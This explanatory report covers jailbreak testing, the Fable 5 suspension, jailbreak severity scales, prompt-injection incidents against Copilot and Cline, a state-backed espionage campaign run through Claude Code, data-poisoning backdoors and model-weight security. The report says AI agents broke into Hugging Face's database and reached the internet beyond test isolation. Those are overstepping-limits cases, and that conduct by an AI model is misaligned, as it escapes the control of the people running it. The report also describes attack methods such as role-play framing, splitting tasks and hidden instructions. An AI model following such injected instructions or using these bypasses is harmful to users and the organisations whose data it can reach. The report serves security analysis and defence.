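An expert can still break a model that passes all of FAR.AI's tests, because FAR.AI uses 1,500 attacks prepared in advance, while an expert studies the particular model. Gleave himself said that a persistent, well-resourced expert needs on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Even two working weeks would be 80 hours, over ten times AISI's seven hours, although the two teams may count time differently.

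The weeks of expert work may matter more to a criminal than the price of the queries. At $100 an hour, three weeks of an expert's time would cost $12,000. But the criminal has to find such an expert first, and a small group with no contacts in the field may not be able to, even with enough money. A government would not have this problem. Once the expert has found a universal jailbreak, someone with no skill can also use it until the company notices.

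### Longer conversations and repeated attempts

FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker can respond to what the model writes. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 conversational attacks in total, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, take on a role or escalate gradually.

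Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.19% of single-prompt attacks and 11.16% of attacks in conversations. The figures were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that a buyer would miss by looking only at the single-prompt results. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes it think before answering, lowered its failure rate in conversations by 45 percentage points.

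But all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts, one of them by 35 points. An attacker in a conversation can always just send the single prompt, so being able to adapt can't make him weaker. The two tests must differ in other ways, such as which requests they contain, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

Cisco's failure rates also can't be compared with FAR.AI's. Conley and Chang aimed to measure the models without the filters or instructions that a finished product would add. The models' single-prompt failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Developers guard these areas much less carefully than biological weapons, so a model that fails in them may still refuse to help with weapons.

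None of these tests covers prompt injection against an agent with tools. The best public evidence on that is still the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, in which participants broke every system, though as few as 0.2% of attempts worked against one model. At that rate, a particular assistant is hard to fool, but an attacker who plants an instruction on a popular web page can succeed by fooling any assistant that reads it. If 10,000 assistants read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey.

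Attackers using prompt injection also have less need for a universal jailbreak, one that works for most of a domain, which is the only kind FAR.AI's tests count. For example, Gleave received an email written by the podcast host's AI assistant and was tempted to reply with an instruction to send him the host's most embarrassing message. He didn't try it, but the attack would have needed to work only for that request.

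### Whether defence is gaining

Gleave worked on adversarial examples for a decade and argued for much of that time that attackers had a lasting advantage. He now thinks defenders with the right technology can win in one kind of case, where the attacker wants detailed help with a harmful task over a long conversation.

Gleave argues that getting a model's help with a weapon is harder than fooling an image classifier, as in the panda example. Fooling a classifier only requires pushing one output across a boundary. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand his request and work on it for thousands of words without triggering a filter or monitor. This is particularly hard if the model reasons before it answers. Gleave said that his team can usually jailbreak the model itself, but that it is very difficult to stop it from writing about the harmful plan in its reasoning,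 where a monitor can read it. If he could choose only one layer of defence, he would have the model reason before answering and have a monitor check the whole transcript.

He also compares jailbreaks to zero-days. An attacker who uses one heavily will attract attention, and the company can then cheaply retrain its filters without retraining the main model. This would hurt a ransomware gang that needs reliable help for months. It gives less protection against someone who wants a single set of instructions and may have them before the company notices and bans the account.

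Gleave says bans are weak. Anthropic doesn't allow accounts in China, but he said everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make it easy to get around the rule. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make it expensive to open many accounts without forcing users to prove who they are. He also doubts that each new layer of defense adds as much security as it seems to. Some detectors read the model's own internal activity, so an attack that confuses the model may also confuse them. Anthropic's evidence that its layers fail independently comes only from old jailbreaks.

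Davies was more pessimistic in December 2025. He agreed that some safeguards had improved a great deal, but said that his team had developed better attacks each time and that the field was a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. Gleave also concedes that current safeguards probably wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded criminal gang. They disagree about whether defenders will pull ahead of attackers if they keep adding layers of safeguards. A useful test would be to have the same experts attack each new generation of models and record how many hours they spend.

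Gleave is doubtful about safeguards against cyberattacks. A company can refuse almost everything that resembles weapons biology and lose few customers, but it can't be as strict about programming, which brings in much of its revenue. Harmful code can also closely resemble ordinary code, as a rootkit (a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer) resembles a device driver. Refusals also hurt defenders. Gleave said that people investigating a break-in had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones would not help them analyse it.

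The companies that did best have worked on this for some time. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI its layered defences in July 2025. They believe others could now catch up using public methods. Grok may be an example. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, as FAR.AI had a month earlier. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third with a score of 93.31. This would be a large improvement if it holds up, but a model can do well on one company's tests and remain weak against other attacks.

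An attacker can also choose a different model. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first leaderboard, but Gleave said that it tests all the leading ones and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. One of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was broken by a jailbreak for its predecessor. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time.

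Better safeguards on Claude and GPT do little to stop someone who can get equally good help elsewhere. They matter most while Claude and GPT can do something dangerous that models with easily broken safeguards can't. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

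## Recorded attacks on AI systems in use

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that it says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Three days later, the US government restricted both versions because of a reported jailbreak.

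### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). FAR.AI's leaderboard tests didn't find one either.

Fable 5's classifiers block requests for hacking help. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets just past the classifiers should then get help only with requests in the margin, where that help is unlikely to do damage.

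Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers within days. According to Politico, as retold in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, they used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 should have withheld. In Anthropic's milder-sounding description, the researchers asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

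Amazon took its findings to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns that week (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*). Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an export control order barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Accounts of the preceding day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source close to the company's position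 told Fortune that Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Semafor added that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but it could not say what evidence they had, and the suspicion remains unverified. Anthropic disputed the suspicion, saying that officials had never mentioned it and that the company blocks access from China. The block is weak evidence, since Gleave said resellers make it easy to get around.

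On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

### How much the bypass gave away

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company then tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

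If these tests are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. The tests are strong evidence about the flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, which might uncover harder flaws in other programs. The comparison with weaker models doesn't rule this out. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result.

The case shows why the classifiers' task is difficult. In a later post, Anthropic says it wants Fable 5 to help defenders find flaws that other widely available models can also find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 can find. A request to repair a program may look exactly the same for either kind of flaw, so the classifiers would have to estimate how hard the flaw is to find, perhaps only after the model has found it.

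To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique. It says that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the remaining answers may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. This figure covers only that technique, so it gives little evidence of what a person could achieve by adapting it. Anthropic also says that government testers who tried the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong.

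The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also noted. Users had already complained that the first version was too strict. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Someone repeating Amazon's experiment might therefore get much the same list of flaws from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards prevented it.

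Most outside commentators thought the government had overreacted. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine called the jailbreak "minor" at most, while admitting that it knew very little about the specifics. Willison (2026) called the order "nuts". Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. His objection to the form of the order would still apply if the jailbreak had been serious.

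Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argues that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. This is probably true, since testers keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every company's models. In the government's favour, nobody outside Amazon had had much time by 12 June to find out how much the technique could do.

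### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Companies rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). No such scale existed for jailbreaks in June 2026, so Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was serious. Anthropic had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it published a draft in July.

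The draft has four criteria. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than he could with the tools he already has, including other AI models. Breadth is how many targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models he needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily he can learn of the jailbreak.

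Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Because the criteria compare a jailbreak with existing tools, its rating falls as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been rated severe, but one that leads a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

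The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a very similar scale in November 2026. The scale scores each criterion from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope (the Forum's word for breadth) measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

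The table applies the Forum's criteria to Amazon's finding. The scores are rough estimates from the public accounts, not an official rating.

| Criterion | What earns a 3 | Amazon's finding | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards | Weaker models matched everything in the report | 0 |
| Capability scope | It works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack task | Several flaws and one exploit, which are closely related tasks | 1 |
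| Ease of deployment | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | Simple to ask, but someone still has to turn flaws into an attack | 1 or 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Anyone can look it up | Techzine reports that the researchers only rephrased a security exercise as a request to fix code | 2 or 3 |

The jailbreak was probably easy to find and use, but this hardly affects its rating. On Anthropic's scale it would get CJS-0, and the Forum also treats a jailbreak with no capability gain as meaningless for its ratings. If the same request had led Fable 5 to a serious flaw in banking software that no other model could find, the capability gain would have been high, and the ease of finding and using the jailbreak would have made the jailbreak worse. The rating therefore depends mostly on a comparison with other models, which Anthropic carried out itself in this case.

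As the Forum stresses, a score of zero doesn't mean that a jailbreak is harmless. If a customer persuades the bookshop's assistant to refund books he never bought, he learns nothing about hacking, so the capability gain is zero, but the shop loses money. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether somebody gained access to data or set off an automatic action. That works better for attacks on agents, where the attacker usually wants the agent's access to data and tools.

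### Prompt injections against products

In June 2025, the start-up Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, chats and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were written as if they were for the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents and followed the instructions by putting confidential text into the web address of a picture. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the picture, which sent the text to the attacker.

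Aim called the attack EchoLeak. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so an attacker could have stolen any of it without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, although it would score zero for capability gain on the new jailbreak scales. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers about five months after Aim reported it, and said that no customers had been affected.

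A 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline reached users. Cline's developers used an AI agent built on Claude to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone could file a report, and the agent read its title. The agent could also run commands on a machine that shared stored files with the system that published new versions of Cline. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions hidden in a title could let an attacker steal, in a few steps, the token that authorises a new version.

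On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of the AI agent Cline that also installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline's developers withdrew it. OpenClaw is not malicious, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have installed almost any software.

Khan said he reported the flaw on 1 January and heard nothing for five weeks. After he published it on 9 February, Cline quickly removed the agent that sorted reports, but cancelled the wrong token, so the stolen one still worked. Cline later cancelled the right one and changed how it publishes new versions. These repairs removed the agent's access and the credentials that an attacker could reach through it, much as David C recommends, but did not make any model better at recognising hidden instructions.

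### A spying campaign that used Claude

The best-documented misuse of a jailbroken model is a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and made public that November. The company calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

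The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness of filters two years earlier, under the name mosaic prompts. Claude searched for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack.

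Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

Anthropic confirmed some of the break-ins, but it is the only source for most of the details. Some security researchers complained that its report left out the technical traces others would need to check it or look for the same attackers. The estimate of 80% to 90% is particularly hard to assess because it depends on how one counts work. Still, the case shows that a jailbreak doesn't have to be technically clever to be useful. The attackers mostly used ordinary hacking tools and gained speed and labour from Claude.

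Other agents have broken into computer systems without any attacker directing them, which is a problem of containment more than of jailbreaking.

### What goes unrecorded

Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the attackers used its servers and sent thousands of requests, at times several per second. Someone who gets one set of dangerous instructions from a chatbot and logs off is much harder to notice, and if they run an open-weight model at home, no company has a record of it. The known cases therefore likely overrepresent large, noisy campaigns against companies that monitor their users well. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which should help it notice more of them.

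Failed attacks are even less likely to become public. One successful attack on Cline doesn't show how many similar agents other people tried to fool, or how often they failed. Ten known successes could have come from 20 attempts or 20 million. Case reports can therefore show that an attack is possible in practice, but not how often it succeeds.

Some reports also can't be checked. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. These reports don't establish how often the training works or how good the resulting advice is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is accurate, the jailbreak succeeded where FAR.AI's prepared attacks had failed.

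A much broader claim, made in July 2026 and still unverified, is that a single jailbreak works on all the flagship models. To confirm it, an independent tester would have to run the jailbreak on each model with a wide range of harmful requests and check whether the answers were useful. A few screenshots of harmful answers would not be enough, since they could come from a narrow jailbreak or from one lucky attempt in hundreds.

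### Reporting a jailbreak

The public record is also thin because people who find jailbreaks often have nobody to report them to, or must promise to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both experienced this. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, he received only an automatic reply.

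In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Google instead offers a button for marking an answer as unsafe, which doesn't let users explain how the jailbreak works.

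OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Each company grades findings against criteria that the researchers can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to discuss jailbreaks without the company's permission, even those it has already fixed.

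Some secrecy is reasonable because criminals could use a jailbreak before the company blocks it, but that reason no longer applies once the fix works. The agreements also don't say clearly whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Since some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, this could leave other models exposed for longer than necessary. The Frontier Model Forum has a system for sharing information about threats, but xAI was not among the six members it listed in 2026.

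Researchers who refuse to sign often post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can find them. Someone posted a DeepSeek jailbreak there that later worked unchanged on the company's next model. Anthropic has warned that without a legitimate and well-paid way to report jailbreaks, people may sell them to criminals.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that written records of a model's risks could help people who later sue the developer for negligence. This may explain some of the missing replies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it does in any particular case. A small or disorganised safety team would also leave emails unanswered.

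After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a more transparent programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Submitters can tell other affected companies and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, and at first covered only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this programme, while keeping its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks closed, because of outside pressure and not because cyberattacks are the greater risk.

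They propose that all developers publish their grading criteria and accept reports year-round. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, warn every affected company at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. These figures would fill some gaps in the record, but only for jailbreaks that people choose to report. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, but AI companies can still choose whether to respond.

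## Security of the computers, weights and software around the models

A jailbreak lets an attacker get answers from a model that its owner still controls, but someone who breaks into the computers that hold the model may not need to fool it.

The most valuable thing an intruder could copy from the company that runs the model behind the bookshop's assistant is the file of weights, because he could then run the model himself without filters and train away its refusals. He would also avoid nearly all of the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

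The intruder could instead change the weights, training the model to behave normally except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. He could do the same without changing the weights directly, by planting text in the training data. Research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting text is easier than experts had thought. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

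The serving software loads the weights and passes questions and answers between users and the model. Whoever controls it can read customers' conversations and switch off the filters. Stolen credentials can let an intruder publish altered software under a company's name, as happened to Cline. An intruder who reaches the assistant's tools can use them without writing a prompt.

### Five levels of security for weights

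RAND interviewed 32 specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of these against real targets. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
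|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Software updates, two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
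| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely separate network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, strong encryption on the main servers doesn't protect a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

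One SL4 measure uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the server, which slows theft because the weights are so large. Two terabytes of weights can be copied out in under half an hour over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second. At a limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, but the server could still send out around 250,000 tokens of answers every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen.

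RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because it required hardware that did not yet exist. The experts agreed on the lower levels but not on the top two. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Outsiders rarely see such operations, so there is little public evidence to settle the question.

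RAND also warns against judging security by the cost of a single attack, because a state that has already paid for its hacking tools can reuse them for very little. The cost-to-break figures on FAR.AI's leaderboard avoid this problem for attackers who start from nothing, but they would be a poor guide to a spy agency's costs.

### Where the companies stand

In 2025, Anthropic said it had met its own ASL-3 security standard, which should stop most attempts to steal its weights. The standard roughly matches RAND's SL3 and did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten other groups with comparable resources. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of the companies' plans, found that only Anthropic said it intended to protect its weights against states. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, and OpenAI had not yet written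 its standard.

Outside estimates are similar. Ladish (2024), who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, put most developers between SL2 and SL3 in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

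These estimates are not fully independent. Ladish had discussed the subject with RAND's researchers, and Thiergart helps lead a group trying to make SL5 possible. Ladish called his figure an informed guess, and Thiergart stressed that the companies had not published their own figures. People who work with developers probably know whether a company has basic protections, but they can't see every forgotten copy of the weights.

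Auditors could check much of this by counting the people with access, looking for stray copies and trying to get the weights out. They can show whether a company had the measures for SL3 on the day of the visit, but not that those measures would defeat a new kind of attack. Ladish points out that ordinary testers can't imitate a state, which can plant a spy among the staff or tamper with a supplier's products. He thinks only governments have the expertise to test SL5 properly.

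Ladish expects the most capable states to make AI companies a priority target, so he thinks the companies need SL5. He says reaching it might take five years of research and guesses that it could cost a third of a company's budget. His main argument is that a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't, even though a theft could harm everyone, so developers won't reach SL5 without government help. He thinks governments have the best attackers and can vet staff more thoroughly, while technology companies have the best defenders.

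Ladish himself considers the problem one of the most solvable in AI safety, because most of the necessary methods already exist. Work on the rest has begun. In 2025, Thiergart's group of about 40 people set out to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, and a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. A published standard makes the work easier to plan, but it doesn't change who pays for it. Nevo, who led RAND's original study, proposes a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

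Thiergart responds to the argument that theft matters less if Chinese developers are catching up anyway. She argues that a close race makes sabotage more attractive, since an intruder who quietly damages a rival's training run could set the rival back months. She also considers research secrets harder to protect than weights, because a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code. RAND makes the same point in a later report, noting that companies can keep weights secured in one place, but know-how is spread across documents, messages and people's heads.

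The burden SL5 would place on companies is a more serious objection. Thiergart says that many of the technical staff at American AI companies are foreign citizens whom the companies can't replace, that government security clearances take too long, and that strict secrecy between teams would slow research badly. She doesn't know whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5. A company might therefore reasonably choose SL4 for a model it sells and reserve SL5 for one it uses only internally.

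### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy a model without breaking in. One of the two methods RAND distinguishes is model extraction, in which the attacker uses a model's outputs to work out its weights. In 2024, Carlini and others recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models this way for less than $20, using details of the outputs that OpenAI then stopped providing. One layer is a small part of a model, and nobody has publicly extracted all the weights of a leading model.

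Distillation, or training one model on another model's answers, is more practical. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are Anthropic's own claims, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models gained.

A student model trained this way has its own weights and usually lacks some of the teacher's abilities, and its maker still has to pay for training, whereas someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities immediately. Limits on outgoing data can stop someone from stealing two terabytes of weights, but they don't stop a customer from collecting answers, which are what the company sells. To defend against distillation, an operator has to spot suspicious accounts and limit each account's queries, and account resellers make both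 harder.

### Failures in software and at suppliers

Much of the software that runs AI models is new, but its flaws are often of a familiar kind. In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a flaw that had spread through several programs for running models, including Meta's Llama Stack, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and the widely used vLLM. Parts of these programs exchanged data in a format called pickle, which can contain commands that the receiving computer runs automatically. An attacker who could reach the connection could take over the server. Programmers have known about this danger for many years, but developers had copied the faulty code from one project to another. Meta had already switched to a safer format in 2024. Nvidia issued a corrected version, and vLLM changed its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw.

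The same month, OpenAI announced a breach at Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel said the attackers had used deceptive text messages, a common way to trick employees into giving up access. The attackers got the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI said they didn't get any conversations, passwords or access keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The attack didn't depend on AI, but the stolen details could help someone write a convincing message to a developer with valuable access.

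ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, during a test of their hacking skills and reached its production database. Anyone who could replace a popular model's files in such a library could reach everyone who downloads it.

Testing contractors are another weak point. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests that the security company Irregular had meant to isolate from it. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Irregular was running the tests in several such incidents. Isolating a test computer is an ordinary engineering task that companies also get wrong with ordinary software, but AI models can look for gaps in the isolation.

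The flaws that Oligo reported and those involved in the Mixpanel breach have well-understood fixes, but planted training data and prompt injection do not, because they exploit how models learn and read. RAND's experts agreed that they were very unsure how practical AI-specific attacks were. For now, someone who wanted to steal a model's weights would probably try stolen passwords and unpatched software first.

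### Zero Energy

RAND's levels assume that skilled attacks need skilled people. In December 2026, AISI published evidence that this is becoming less true.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company with valuable research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, each with its own accounts. It encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. The tested models started with access to one computer and no passwords. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research section, which would give them control of that section's Windows machines.

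AISI's earlier simulations contained a planted series of weaknesses that led to the goal. Zero Energy has no planted series, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
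| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all twelve times. So the result is not luck, but it applies to one network under particular conditions. Several of those conditions helped the models:

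- AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking requests. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the public version has stricter ones.
- Nobody was watching the network. A real security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra.
- A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
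- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the test, because AISI says it put the models in a position of "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The results therefore show what a model can do once inside, but are little evidence of whether it could get in from outside. This is limited comfort for many companies, because an employee who falls for one deceptive email can give an attacker the same foothold. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

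The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks. But it had no careless users or neglected old machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He doesn't think the test proves that they could reliably break into a well-protected network or evade a good security team.

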